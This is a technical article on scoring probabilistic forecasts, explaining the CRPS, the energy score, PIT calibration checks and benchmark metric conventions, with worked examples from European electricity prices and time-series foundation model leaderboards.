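# Scoring probabilistic forecasts: the CRPS, the energy score and calibration error

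## What a probabilistic forecast is and what a score should reward

A probabilistic forecast is a probability distribution over a quantity that is not yet known, such as tomorrow's temperature or next year's inflation, whereas a point forecast is a single number. Weather services routinely issue probabilistic forecasts, the Bank of England publishes its inflation outlook as one, and financial firms use them for the future value of portfolios. Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule computes a numerical score from the forecast and the outcome. People can then rank competing forecasters or models by their average score over many occasions.

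A probabilistic forecast is hard to score because it is a distribution, while the outcome is a single value. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) integrates the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step function that rises from 0 to 1 at the outcome. The energy score extends the CRPS to several quantities forecast together, and the expected calibration error (ECE) compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies. These measures can rank the same two forecasts differently. Electricity prices show these differences well because they jump, fall below zero and are published a whole day at a time.

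### Three ways to write a forecast down

A forecaster might predict the wholesale price of electricity at 6 pm tomorrow, in euros per megawatt-hour (MWh). The forecaster usually reports the predictive distribution, F, as a cumulative distribution function, a list of quantiles or an ensemble.

For every price y, the cumulative distribution function gives the probability F(y) that the actual price will be y or lower. If F(130) = 0.75 and F(95) = 0.25, the forecaster puts a 50% chance on a price between €95 and €130. A model can produce such a function by assuming a family of distributions and predicting its parameters, such as the mean and variance of a normal distribution.

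Quantiles go the other way, from probabilities to prices. The quantile at level 0.75 is the price that the outcome will stay at or below with probability 75%, here €130. A forecast might consist of five quantiles: €70 at level 0.05, €95 at 0.25, €110 at 0.5, €130 at 0.75 and €210 at 0.95. This list is compact, but it doesn't show how probability is spread beyond its ends. It gives a 5% chance of a price above €210 without distinguishing €250 from €900. This matters because prices can be far above €210. On 2 December 2026, The Brussels Times' *Electricity prices set to hit record highs* (2026) gave an expected Belgian price of €813 for 6 to 7 pm the next day, the third-highest hourly price ever recorded there.

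An ensemble is a finite set of sampled outcomes, say 100 possible prices for 6 pm, that represents the distribution. Meteorologists made the format common. They perturb their best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, run a weather model forward from each perturbed state, and treat the results as a sample. Much simpler methods also work. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) builds one reference forecast of wind speed two hours ahead by adding each of the 19 most recent errors of the rule "no change" to the current wind speed. An ensemble converts directly into a cumulative distribution that rises in equal steps, one per member. Taken literally, that distribution gives no probability to prices above the largest member.

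### One hour and the whole day

Buyers and sellers trade most European electricity for next-day delivery in a day-ahead auction. They submit bids for every delivery period, and the auction sets all the prices at once. Lipiecki and Weron (2026) point out in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* that the hourly prices are related because the same information set determines them all. It is therefore natural to forecast them as a vector, with one entry per delivery period.

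In research on prices up to 2025, that vector usually has 24 hourly entries. The German day-ahead market switched to quarter-hourly blocks in October 2025, according to *Net export of electricity in the first quarter*, a bulletin from SMARD, the German network regulator's data platform, so an auction there now sets 96 prices. Lipiecki and Weron, whose test period runs from 2021 to 2025, aggregate the 15-minute series in their data to hourly values.

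A forecast of such a vector includes a marginal distribution for each hour's price and a joint distribution for all the hours. The marginals do not determine the joint distribution, because they do not describe how the prices move together. Suppose that the price at 6 pm and the price at 7 pm each have a 90% chance of being €80 and a 10% chance of being €480. If the two spikes always coincide, a retailer that buys one MWh in each hour pays €960 on one day in ten and €160 on the rest. If the hours are independent, the retailer pays €960 on one day in a hundred, €560 on 18 days in a hundred, when only one hour spikes, and €160 on the rest. The average bill is €240 and each hour's quantiles are the same in both cases, but a retailer with little cash in reserve faces quite different risks.

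Separate quantile lists for 24 hours therefore leave out how prices in different hours depend on each other, which a retailer or a battery operator needs to know. An ensemble can supply this if each member is a path of 24 prices for the whole day, so that a member with a spike at 6 pm also shows what happens at 7 pm. Averaging the CRPS over the hours scores only the marginal distributions, while the energy score evaluates the joint forecast of all 24 prices.

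### Proper scores

A forecaster who knows how the grading works might be tempted to report something other than what they believe. A good score removes the temptation. Write s(F, x) for the penalty when the forecaster states F and the value x occurs, and S(F, G) for the expected penalty when the outcomes actually come from the distribution G. The score is proper if

S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for every F and G,

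so that nobody who believes G can expect to do better by stating something else. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when F = G. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, set out the theory with the opposite sign, as rewards to maximise. Here lower is better throughout.

Improper scores can look perfectly sensible. Statisticians have chosen between models with a quantity called the predictive model choice criterion, which adds the squared distance between the forecast's mean and the outcome to the forecast's variance. A low total requires a mean close to the outcome and a narrow distribution, which sounds like a description of a good forecast. Now apply it to the 6 pm price above, €80 with probability 0.9 and €480 with probability 0.1. The mean is €120 and the variance is

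0.9 × (80 − 120)² + 0.1 × (480 − 120)² = 1,440 + 12,960 = 14,400.

An honest forecaster states this distribution. The expected squared distance from the mean is 14,400 and the stated variance adds another 14,400, so the expected penalty is 28,800. If the forecaster instead states that the price will be €120 for certain, the expected squared distance is the same but the stated variance is zero, and the expected penalty halves to 14,400. The second forecast scores better even though it gives full certainty to a price that cannot occur and leaves out the one-in-ten chance of a spike. Gneiting and Raftery prove that the best strategy under this criterion is always to quote the mean as if it were certain.

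The CRPS ranks the forecasts in the opposite order. On the same prices, the honest distribution has an expected CRPS of 36 (lower is better), while a forecast of €120 with certainty has 72. Even the best single-price forecast, €80, has 40.

Gneiting and Raftery show that the linear score, which is the probability density that the forecast placed on the outcome, is also improper. Suppose the forecaster believes that the outcome follows a standard normal distribution. Reporting that belief gives an expected score of 0.28, but reporting a uniform distribution between −0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.38, even though the forecaster expects 62% of outcomes to fall outside that range. Taking the logarithm of the density instead gives a strictly proper score.

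A proper score guarantees only that no forecast beats the true distribution on average. On a single evening an overconfident forecast can be lucky and beat it, so forecasters need to be compared over many days, and over the same days. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of situations mix the forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the task, and a calm year on the power market is easier to forecast than a turbulent one. The usual remedy is a skill score, which expresses a forecaster's average score as a relative improvement over a reference forecast, but skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For one skill score, based on the Brier score for yes-or-no events, the gain from dishonest reporting fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.

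A more important limit is that propriety guarantees only that the true distribution has the lowest expected score. Real forecasters never have the true distribution, and two proper scores may rank the same imperfect forecasts differently.

### Calibration and sharpness

Propriety is a property of the score, while calibration and sharpness describe the forecasts. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the forecasts are calibrated, then over many days the price should be at or below the 0.75 quantile about 75% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, so unlike calibration it doesn't depend on the outcomes. It is often measured by the average width of a prediction interval. For the 6 pm forecast above, the central 90% interval runs from €70 to €210, a width of €140.

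The standard tool for checking calibration is the probability integral transform (PIT), F(x), which is the forecast's cumulative probability at the value x that occurred. If the 6 pm price is €130, the PIT is 0.75. When the forecaster states the true distribution each time, and that distribution is continuous, the PIT values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so their histogram should be flat. A U-shaped histogram often means the distributions are too narrow, because too many outcomes land in the tails. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means bias. With an ensemble, forecasters instead plot a histogram of the outcome's rank among the sorted members.

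A flat histogram is necessary for an ideal forecast and far from sufficient. Gneiting and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round a random number μ, drawn from a standard normal distribution, represented everything that anyone could know in advance, and the outcome then came from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Four forecasters competed:

- The ideal forecaster stated that distribution.
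- The climatological forecaster ignored μ and always stated the long-run distribution, normal with mean 0 and variance 2.
- The "unfocused" forecaster mixed the true distribution half and half with a copy shifted up or down by 1 at random.
- The fourth, named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, picked at random among three wrong forecasts: one too high, one too low and one too wide.

All four produced PIT histograms that were essentially flat.

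| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of the interval | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |

The forecasters have similar coverage but clearly different widths, and the CRPS ranks them in the same order as the widths do. This illustrates the principle that Gneiting and colleagues propose: maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because anyone can make a sharp forecast by stating a single price with certainty. Among calibrated forecasters, the one with the narrower distributions has made better use of the available information.

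The link between this principle and ideal forecasting is a conjecture, and a flat PIT histogram is too weak a condition to support it, as a counterexample shows. Suppose prices are volatile on half the days, with a true variance of 1, and calm on the other half, with a true variance of 0.0625. A forecaster who states a suitably shaped distribution with variance 0.625 on volatile days and 0.156 on calm days is overconfident on the volatile days and too cautious on the calm ones. The two errors cancel exactly when all the days go into one histogram, so the forecaster passes the PIT check with a smaller average variance than the truth, 0.39 against 0.53. Separate histograms for the volatile and calm days would reveal the errors.

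Proper scores such as the CRPS measure calibration and sharpness together in a single number. The ECE measures only calibration, so the climatological forecaster in the simulation would have an almost perfect ECE.

### Spikes, heavy tails and negative prices

A spike is a short, extreme price move, up or down. A distribution has heavy tails when extreme values are much more likely than they would be under a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. In Germany in 2025, the average day-ahead price was €89.32 per MWh, and the highest was €583.40, from 5 to 6 pm on 20 January, according to SMARD's *The electricity market in 2025* (2026). Under a normal distribution centred on that average, even with a generous standard deviation of €80, a price that high would occur less than once in a billion hours. The 2024 maximum was even higher, at €936.28. The German authorities investigated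 that winter's peaks for market abuse and found no evidence of it.

The lower tail is just as unusual. German prices were negative in 573 of the 8,760 hours of 2025, up from 457 hours in 2024, and the lowest was −€250.32. This happens when generation is inflexible and demand is weak, typically on summer weekends and public holidays. Montel's *European Electricity Market Summary 2025* also counts more than 500 negative hours in France, Spain and the Netherlands, and more than 600 in Sweden.

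The range has widened since. In the second quarter of 2026 the German price fell to −€500 in the early afternoon of 1 May, a public holiday with clear skies over most of Europe, and rose to €747.10 on the evening of 24 June, during a heatwave. SMARD's *The electricity market in the second quarter of 2026* (2026) explains that the June spike occurred because demand for cooling stayed high after sunset while solar output faded, together with little wind and some conventional plants being down for summer maintenance. Prices were negative in 1,006 of the quarter's 8,736 quarter-hours.

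On 3 December 2026, a cold day with little wind, the average German wholesale electricity price was €558.05, more than double the previous day's €237.84. The price peaked at €994.19 in the quarter-hour from 4.45 to 5 pm. These figures come from exchange data in *Avrupa'nın bazı ülkelerinde toptan elektrik fiyatları 4 yılın zirvesini gördü*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı on the highest wholesale prices in four years.

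Price spikes are rare and come in clusters. In Germany, the price exceeded €300 in only 40 hours of 2025, fewer than one in 200. In the second quarter of 2026, it exceeded €300 in 86 quarter-hours, and 68 of them fell within the 13 days of the June heatwave.

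## The continuous ranked probability score

The CRPS is the standard score for a predictive distribution of a single quantity, such as the price in one delivery hour. Matheson and Winkler proposed it in 1976, and atmospheric scientists returned to it in the early 2000s. It has three equivalent formulas. The integral formula defines the score, the quantile formula suits models that output quantiles, and the distance formula suits ensembles.

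### Three formulas for one score

The step in the CRPS is the cumulative distribution that a forecaster would have stated if they had known the price x in advance. The score squares the gap between this step and the actual forecast F at every price u and adds up the squares:

CRPS(F, x) = ∫ (F(u) − 1{u ≥ x})² du.

Here 1{u ≥ x} is the step, equal to 1 if u is at least x and to 0 otherwise. At a single price, such as €100, the squared gap is the Brier score for the yes-or-no question of whether the price will be €100 or lower. Gneiting and Raftery therefore describe the CRPS as the integral of the Brier scores at all possible thresholds. The CRPS thus rewards probability placed near the outcome. If the price is €130, probability at €129 improves the CRPS almost as much as probability at €130, but it does not improve the logarithmic score.

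Many models output quantiles, and the usual score for a single quantile is the pinball loss. If q is the forecast quantile at level τ, the loss is

τ × (x − q) if the price is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − x) if it is below.

Take the quantile of €210 at level 0.95 from the 6 pm forecast. A price of €310 costs 0.95 × 100 = 95, while a price of €110 costs only 0.05 × 100 = 5. Prices above this quantile should be rare, so each euro of error on that side costs 19 times as much. This asymmetry gives forecasters a reason to report the true quantile. Raising q by a small amount adds 1 − τ per euro whenever the price ends up below q and saves τ per euro whenever it ends up above. The two effects balance when the price falls below q with probability exactly τ. Averaging the pinball loss over all levels from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives the CRPS:

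CRPS(F, x) = 2 ∫₀¹ (pinball loss of the quantile at level τ) dτ.

This agrees with the integral formula because both add up the same weighted area, one in vertical strips and the other in horizontal ones. Below the outcome x, the integral formula adds F(u)² at each price u, and F(u)² is the integral of 2τ over the levels τ from 0 to F(u). Each point under the curve at height τ therefore has weight 2τ. The points at that height run from the quantile q to x, so they contribute 2τ × (x − q), which is twice the pinball loss. Above the outcome, the points between the curve and 1 have weight 2(1 − τ), and the same step gives 2(1 − τ) × (q − x).

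The distance formula needs only averages:

CRPS(F, x) = E|X − x| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from F. From the average distance between forecast and outcome, it subtracts half the average distance between two draws. To derive it, write H(u) for the step. The distance between two numbers is the length of the stretch of prices u for which exactly one of the numbers is at or below u. For a draw X and the outcome x, this happens at u with probability F + H − 2FH. For two draws it happens with probability 2F(1 − F), half of which is F − F². Subtracting leaves F² − 2FH + H. Because H is always 0 or 1, it equals its own square, and the expression is (F − H)².

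The CRPS cannot be negative, so a forecaster cannot lower it indefinitely by widening the ensemble, even though the spread enters with a minus sign. In *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS* (2025), a memorandum from ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, Ruparell and colleagues address this concern with the integral formula, in which the squared gap cannot be negative. The triangle inequality also shows this. On average, two draws are at most twice as far from each other as a draw is from the outcome, so the subtracted term never exceeds the first one.

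### A three-member ensemble by hand

Suppose an ensemble forecast of the 6 pm price has members €90, €120 and €180, and the price turns out to be €150. The forecast's cumulative distribution is 0 below €90, rises to 1/3 at €90 and 2/3 at €120, and reaches 1 at €180. It differs from the step function at €150 on three intervals.

| Prices | F | Step at €150 | Squared gap | Width | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
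| €90 to €120 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 | 30 | 3.33 |
| €120 to €150 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 | 30 | 13.33 |
| €150 to €180 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/9 | 30 | 3.33 |

The contributions add up to 20, and the distance formula gives the same result. The members are 60, 30 and 30 away from the price, an average of 40. Of the nine ordered pairs of members, three pair a member with itself, at distance zero, and the other six have distances of 30, 60 and 90, each occurring twice. The average distance over all nine pairs is 360/9 = 40. Half of that is 20, so the score is 40 − 20 = 20.

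A forecast that states one price with certainty has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error. A forecast of €120 would score 30 on the same evening. The CRPS is in the same unit as the price, here euros per MWh, so forecasters can compare it directly with the mean absolute error of a point forecast. Benchmark designers rely on this property to score models without a probabilistic output. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for general forecasting models, treats the point forecast of such a model as an ensemble of one.

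### What a wrong forecast costs

The proof that the CRPS is proper takes two lines. Suppose that outcomes come from a distribution G while the forecaster states F. At a given price u, the outcome is at or below u with probability G, in which case the squared gap is (F − 1)², and otherwise it is F². The expected squared gap is

G(F − 1)² + (1 − G)F² = (F − G)² + G(1 − G).

Integrating over all prices gives the expected score in the notation used above for proper scores:

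S(F, G) = ∫ (F(u) − G(u))² du + ∫ G(u)(1 − G(u)) du.

The second integral does not depend on the forecast. It is the score of a forecaster who states the true distribution G, and it equals half the average distance between two independent outcomes. The first integral is the added penalty for stating F, and it is zero only when F and G are equal. Statisticians can also split the average score over many forecasts into components, one of which measures calibration.

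We can now derive the expected scores of 36, 40 and 72 in the earlier example, where the price is €80 with probability 0.9 and €480 with probability 0.1. Between €80 and €480, G is 0.9, so the unavoidable part, due to uncertainty in the market, is 0.9 × 0.1 × 400 = 36. The forecaster's mistake of stating €80 with certainty makes F equal to 1 on the same stretch and adds 0.1² × 400 = 4, a tenth of the total of 40. Stating €120 with certainty instead adds 0.9² × 40 = 32.4 between €80 and €120 and 0.1² × 360 = 3.6 between €120 and €480, for a total of 72.

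The distance formula requires a forecast with a finite mean, since otherwise both of its terms are infinite. The integral can be finite without one. For example, the Cauchy distribution has tails so heavy that its mean does not exist, but its F shrinks like 1/|u| in the lower tail, so the area under F² there is finite. If the outcomes themselves have no finite mean, however, ∫ G(1 − G) is infinite, so every forecast has an infinite expected score and the true distribution ties with all the others. Gneiting and Raftery accordingly state that the CRPS is strictly proper among distributions with a finite mean and only proper in general.

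For some families of distributions the integral has a closed form. If the forecast is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and z = (x − μ)/σ, then

CRPS = σ × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With a mean of €120 and a standard deviation of €30, a price of exactly €120 scores 7.0, a price of €150 scores 18.1 and a price of €300 scores 163.1. Far from the mean, the score is almost exactly the absolute error minus 0.564σ, so it grows in a straight line and each additional euro of error costs one euro.

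If the observation is drawn from the normal forecast distribution, the expected score is σ/√π, or 0.564σ. This matches the ideal forecaster's 0.56 in the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues. Forecasting only the correct mean gives an expected score of 0.798σ, which is 41% higher. A normal forecast with the correct mean but half the true standard deviation gives 0.610σ, only 8% higher. Differences of a few per cent between models can therefore reflect substantial differences in their predictive distributions.

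### Scoring a sample

For most models the CRPS has no closed form, so forecasters estimate it from an ensemble. *Ensemble forecasts*, in the documentation of the Python library scoringrules, lists several algorithms. The distance formula compares every member with every other, so the work grows with the square of the ensemble size. Sorting the members first is faster. After sorting, member i of n serves as the quantile at level (2i − 1)/2n, and the CRPS is twice the average pinball loss of the members. In the example above, the levels are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, the losses are 10, 15 and 5, and twice their average is again 20. An algorithm based on probability-weighted moments also sorts the members and returns the same value. Numerical integration adds a small error.

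All these algorithms give the exact score of a forecast that consists of those three prices and nothing else. A researcher, however, may regard the members as random draws from a model's distribution and want to score the model. In that case the result is too high on average. Of the n² ordered pairs, n match a member with itself and contribute a distance of zero, so the ensemble understates the spread of the model by a factor of (n − 1)/n. The expected excess is

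(1/2n) × E|X − X′|.

For a model that predicts the true distribution, this excess is 1/n of the score, or 33% with three samples, 10% with ten and 1% with a hundred. Two identical models therefore receive different scores if they draw different numbers of samples. Aksu and colleagues drew 20 samples when they evaluated the Chronos family of forecasting models, so the formula gives an excess of 5%. In September 2026, many neighbouring models on the same benchmark's leaderboard had scores less than 1% apart.

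The "fair" CRPS removes this bias by leaving out the pairs that match a member with itself, so it divides the sum of the distances by n(n − 1) instead of n². In the example, the average distance between members becomes 360/6 = 60, and the fair score is 40 − 60/2 = 10, half the ordinary score.

The correction is valid only for random draws. When the members are sorted, the fair score places the lowest at level 0 and the highest at level 1, so it doesn't penalize the lowest for being too low or the highest for being too high. If the €90 member were −€400 instead, the fair score would still be 10, while the ordinary score would rise from 20 to 74. The missing penalty does no harm over many random ensembles, because a model that often produces −€400 will sometimes produce it twice in one ensemble, and the fair score penalizes the second one. With a fixed list of values, the same extreme value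 can go unpenalized every time.

Michaël Zamo and Philippe Naveau compared estimators of the CRPS in 2018 on simulated data, for which they could calculate the exact score. They found that the best estimator depends on whether the forecast is given as a random sample or a set of quantiles. To see the size of the effect, suppose the true distribution is standard normal and the forecaster knows it, so the exact expected score is 0.564, but the forecast is represented by only three values.

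| The three values | Expected ordinary score | Expected fair score |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 0.752 | 0.564 |
| Quantiles at levels 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 | 0.599 | 0.384 |

For random draws, the fair formula is correct on average. For quantiles, the ordinary formula is 6% too high, while the fair formula is 32% too low and would make a coarse list of quantiles look better than it is. These errors shrink as the number of values grows, but comparing a model that samples with one that outputs quantiles requires a different estimator for each.

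The ordinary formula can make sense even for random draws. By default, scoringrules treats the ensemble as the forecast itself, because decision-makers have only its members to work with. For example, a battery operator who plans with 20 price paths bears the consequences of having so few. The fair score is better for a researcher deciding which model to develop further, since anyone can draw more samples later.

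### Why published values are often not comparable

Some published CRPS values are half what they should be. Lipiecki and Weron note that several studies of electricity prices average the pinball loss over the 99 percentiles and call the result the CRPS, leaving out the factor of two. A score of 5 in one of these studies therefore corresponds to a CRPS of about 10. Other authors include the factor in the weights. In *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*, a study of French electricity demand, de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026) multiply the pinball loss at each percentile by 0.02, the distance between its two neighbouring levels. These weights add up to almost two, so the result is a full CRPS.

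When a paper does not give its formula for the CRPS, readers can compare the reported score with the mean absolute error of the median forecast. If the forecast is the true distribution, the expected CRPS is 67% of that error for a uniform distribution, 71% for a normal distribution and 75% for a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. In the example with prices of €80 and €480, the ratio is 90%. A reported "CRPS" that is only 35% of the mean absolute error is therefore probably an average pinball loss.

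Time-series foundation models are large models pretrained on many series and applied to new ones with little or no further training. The two most widely used benchmarks for these models score forecasts at nine quantile levels, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, according to *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, September 2026), a report on a new family of such models. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (October 2026) uses the same nine levels.

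GIFT-Eval calls its metric the CRPS. For each of nine quantile levels, the benchmark doubles the pinball loss, sums it over all series and time steps of a dataset, and divides by the sum of the absolute outcomes. It then averages the nine results and divides by the same average for a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier, such as the same hour of the previous day. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios over 97 tasks.

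The second benchmark, *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), has 100 tasks, including day-ahead electricity prices. Its metric, the scaled quantile loss, divides the loss on each series by that series' average seasonal change in the past. If one dataset contains a price series around €100 and another around €10, errors on the more expensive series dominate the GIFT-Eval figure, whereas fev-bench gives the two series similar weight. Within a single series, both benchmarks divide every model's loss by the same number, so the scaling doesn't change the ranking.

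For their larger model, t0-beta, Meyer and colleagues report a CRPS of 0.4738 on GIFT-Eval, where lower is better, and a skill score of 46.7% on fev-bench, where higher is better. The CRPS figure means that the model's loss is on average 47% of the seasonal naive forecast's, and the skill score means that its loss is about 53% of the naive forecast's. Neither number is in euros, and nobody can convert it back without the original data.

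Papers can print different formulas for the same metric. Shchur and colleagues write the scaled quantile loss with a factor of two and a sum over the nine levels. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* uses the same fev software but prints an average over the levels. Taken literally, the two formulas differ by a factor of at least nine. Constant factors cancel in a skill score, so the leaderboard is unaffected, but a reader who copied raw losses from one paper into the other's table would make a large error.

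### What nine levels leave out

A coarse grid changes the score even for a perfect forecast. If a standard normal distribution is both the forecast and the truth, twice the average pinball loss over the nine levels is 0.617, 9% above the exact CRPS of 0.564. With 99 percentiles the excess is about 1%. The nine-level average is higher because it leaves out the outermost levels, where the pinball loss is small. Dividing by a baseline's score on the same grid removes some, but not necessarily all, of this distortion.

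The more serious problem is that no part of the forecast below the 10% quantile or above the 90% quantile affects the score. Suppose two models agree on all nine quantiles for 6 pm, and so get the same score whatever the price, but one puts its 99% quantile at €250 and the other at €900. If the price reaches €900, the loss at the 99% level is 0.99 × 650 = 643.5 for the first model and zero for the second. On an ordinary evening with a price of €130, it is 1.2 for the first and 7.7 for the second.

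Meyer and colleagues measured how inaccurate a model can be in this region. Their smaller model, t0-alpha, outputs five quantiles between 10% and 90%. When a user requests a level outside that range, the released software returns the nearest quantile the model outputs. Over all of GIFT-Eval, 10.9% of outcomes fell below the supposed 1% quantile, and only 89.3% fell below the supposed 99% quantile. They then replaced the flat ends with exponential tails, without retraining the model. The shares became 1.6% and 98.4%, and the normalised pinball loss fell from 0.110 to 0.064 at the 1% level and from 0.164 to 0.088 at the 99% level. The model's GIFT-Eval score did not change, because the new tails left the nine scored quantiles as they were.

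The same problem affects comparisons between models. On the GIFT-Eval leaderboard, Amazon's Chronos-2 had a CRPS of 0.4854 and TiRex, another pretrained model, had 0.4885, a difference of 0.6%. On 12 of the benchmark's tasks, Meyer and colleagues found that 0.9% of outcomes fell below the 1% quantile of Chronos-2, against 9.9% for TiRex, whose software also repeats its outermost quantile. Chronos-2 did worse in the middle of the distribution, where its central 80% interval contained only 74.4% of outcomes, against 79.4% for TiRex. The leaderboard reflects only the difference in the middle, but a retailer who buys protection against a one-in-a-hundred price needs to know about both.

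The quantile levels a model produces also depend on its training. Chronos-2 learns 21 levels, including 1% and 99%, while Moirai-2 and TimesFM-2.5, two other pretrained models that Lipiecki and Weron test on electricity prices, output only the nine deciles. Getting a dense grid from nine deciles requires a rule for the tails, and the resulting CRPS partly measures that rule. Moirai-2 has its own procedure, which feeds its predicted deciles back into the model and samples from the results.

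A dense grid includes the tails in the score but gives them little weight. When a normal forecast matches the true distribution, the levels below 10% and above 90% make up a fifth of all levels but contribute only 7% of the expected CRPS. In the French demand study, de Vilmarest and colleagues let the variance of their forecast depend on conditions such as temperature and holidays. This improved the pinball loss by 14% at the 1% level and by 11% at the 99% level, but the CRPS, computed from all 99 percentiles, improved only from 285 to 281 megawatts, or little more than 1%. They therefore plot the pinball loss at each level alongside the CRPS to show where in the distribution the gain occurred.

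## The energy score

Gneiting and Raftery introduced the energy score as a generalisation of the CRPS's distance formula. It is probably the most widely used score for joint forecasts, such as those of a day's 24 hourly prices. The dependence between hours in a forecast affects the score, but in practice only slightly.

### From one price to a vector

Let x be the vector of prices that occurred, and let X and X′ be two independent draws from the forecast F, each a full path of prices. The energy score is

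ES(F, x) = E‖X − x‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. If a path misses the price by €30 in one hour and by €40 in another, its distance from the outcome is €50. With a single hour, the length is just the absolute value, and the formula becomes the distance formula for the CRPS.

A more general version raises both distances to a power β between 0 and 2. Most researchers use β = 1, which keeps the score in euros per MWh. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, mention smaller values as an option for heavy-tailed data, because the score needs E‖X‖^β to be finite. The value 2 is excluded because it would give all forecasts with the same mean the same score. At β = 2, the first term equals the squared distance from the forecast's mean to the outcome plus the forecast's total variance, and the second term subtracts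 that variance, leaving only the squared distance.

Squaring the hourly errors gives large ones a lot of weight in the energy score. If a single-path forecast is wrong by €400 in one hour and by €10 in each of the other 23, its energy score is €403, compared with €400 if the other hours had been perfect. Those 23 hours would account for more than a third of the average hourly CRPS.

The earlier example of the retailer with two evening hours shows that the energy score penalizes errors in the dependence between outcomes. Each hour has a 90% chance of a price of €80 and a 10% chance of €480, and the two spikes always coincide. Two independent draws from this distribution differ with probability 0.18, in which case they are √(400² + 400²) = €565.7 apart. The true distribution's expected score is half the average distance between draws, 0.09 × 565.7 = 50.9. A forecast that treats the hours as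 independent has an average distance of 122.9 to the outcome. Subtracting 68.2 for the forecast's own spread gives an expected score of 54.7, which is worse because lower scores are better.

| Forecast for the two hours | Expected CRPS per hour | Expected energy score |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes coincide (the truth) | 36 | 50.9 |
| Spikes are independent | 36 | 54.7 |
| €80 in both hours for certain | 40 | 56.6 |
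| Spikes coincide, but every price is €100 too high | 118 | 166.9 |

The CRPS cannot distinguish between the first two forecasts, but the energy score can. Its penalty is 3.8 for the wrong dependence and 5.7 for ruling out spikes altogether.

### The energy distance and strict propriety

If outcomes Y come from the distribution G, a forecaster who states F pays on average

S(F, G) − S(G, G) = E‖X − Y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖ − ½ E‖Y − Y′‖

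more than one who states G. This is half the energy distance between F and G, as Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022) point out in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*. Some authors leave out the factor of two, and others take a square root. Statisticians also use the energy distance to test whether data fit a distribution or whether variables are independent, and Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Energy statistics*, review this family of methods.

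The score is proper because the gap is never negative, and strictly proper because it is zero only when F and G are the same. One proof reduces the vector to weighted sums of the 24 hourly prices, with weights whose squares add up to one. Equal weights give a multiple of the day's average price, while a positive weight at 7 pm and a negative one at 1 pm give a price spread that a battery could earn. The length of any vector is a constant times the average absolute value of these sums over all directions of the weights, and for 24 hours the constant is 6.08. The energy score is therefore 6.08 times the average CRPS of the weighted sums. Since the CRPS is strictly proper, the gap is zero only if the forecast gives the right distribution for almost every weighted sum, and by a theorem of Cramér and Wold, the distributions of these sums determine the joint distribution.

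This argument covers β = 1. For the general case, Ziel and Berk write the energy distance as a weighted integral of the squared difference between the two distributions' characteristic functions, which also determine a distribution. The score is strictly proper for 0 < β < 2 among forecasts with finite E‖X‖^β.

Strict propriety guarantees that a wrong forecast has a worse expected score than the true distribution, but not how much worse. The energy score averages over all directions, most of which mix positive and negative weights more or less at random. The day's average price, on which the retailer's bill depends, is only one of these directions.

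### Why wrong dependence costs so little

A calculation with normal distributions shows how small the gap is. Suppose d hourly prices, each rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, are jointly normal, with correlation a_ij between hours i and j. The forecaster states the correct distribution for every hour but treats the hours as independent. This worsens the expected energy score by the gap above, with X drawn from the forecast and Y from the truth.

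All three differences in that formula are normal vectors with mean zero and variance 2 in every hour. They differ only in the covariance between hours i and j, which is a_ij for X − Y, 0 for X − X′ and 2a_ij for Y − Y′. Write this covariance as t × a_ij, with t equal to 1, 0 or 2. The length of such a vector has the same distribution as

r × √(2 + tq), where q = Σ a_ij u_i u_j over all i ≠ j.

Here r is the length of a vector of d independent standard normal numbers and u is its direction, which is independent of r. For weak correlations q is small, and the square root is approximately

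√2 × (1 + tq/4 − t²q²/32).

Now combine the three terms with their weights 1, −½ and −½. The constants cancel, and so do the terms in q, because ¼ − ½ × 2/4 = 0. In the q² terms, −1/32 + ½ × 4/32 leaves 1/32. The extra cost is therefore about √2/32 × E[r] × E[q²]. The average of q² is 2/(d(d + 2)) times the sum of the squared correlations, and E[r] is close to √d. For large d this gives

extra cost ≈ √(2d)/(16d²) × (sum of the squared off-diagonal correlations).

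With 24 hours and a correlation of 0.2 between every pair, the sum has 552 terms of 0.04 each and equals 22.08. The formula gives a penalty of 0.017 on a score of about 3.4, or 0.5%. This is too high because the formula omits the higher powers of q, which are not quite negligible. Numerical integration of the exact expression gives 0.011, or 0.3%.

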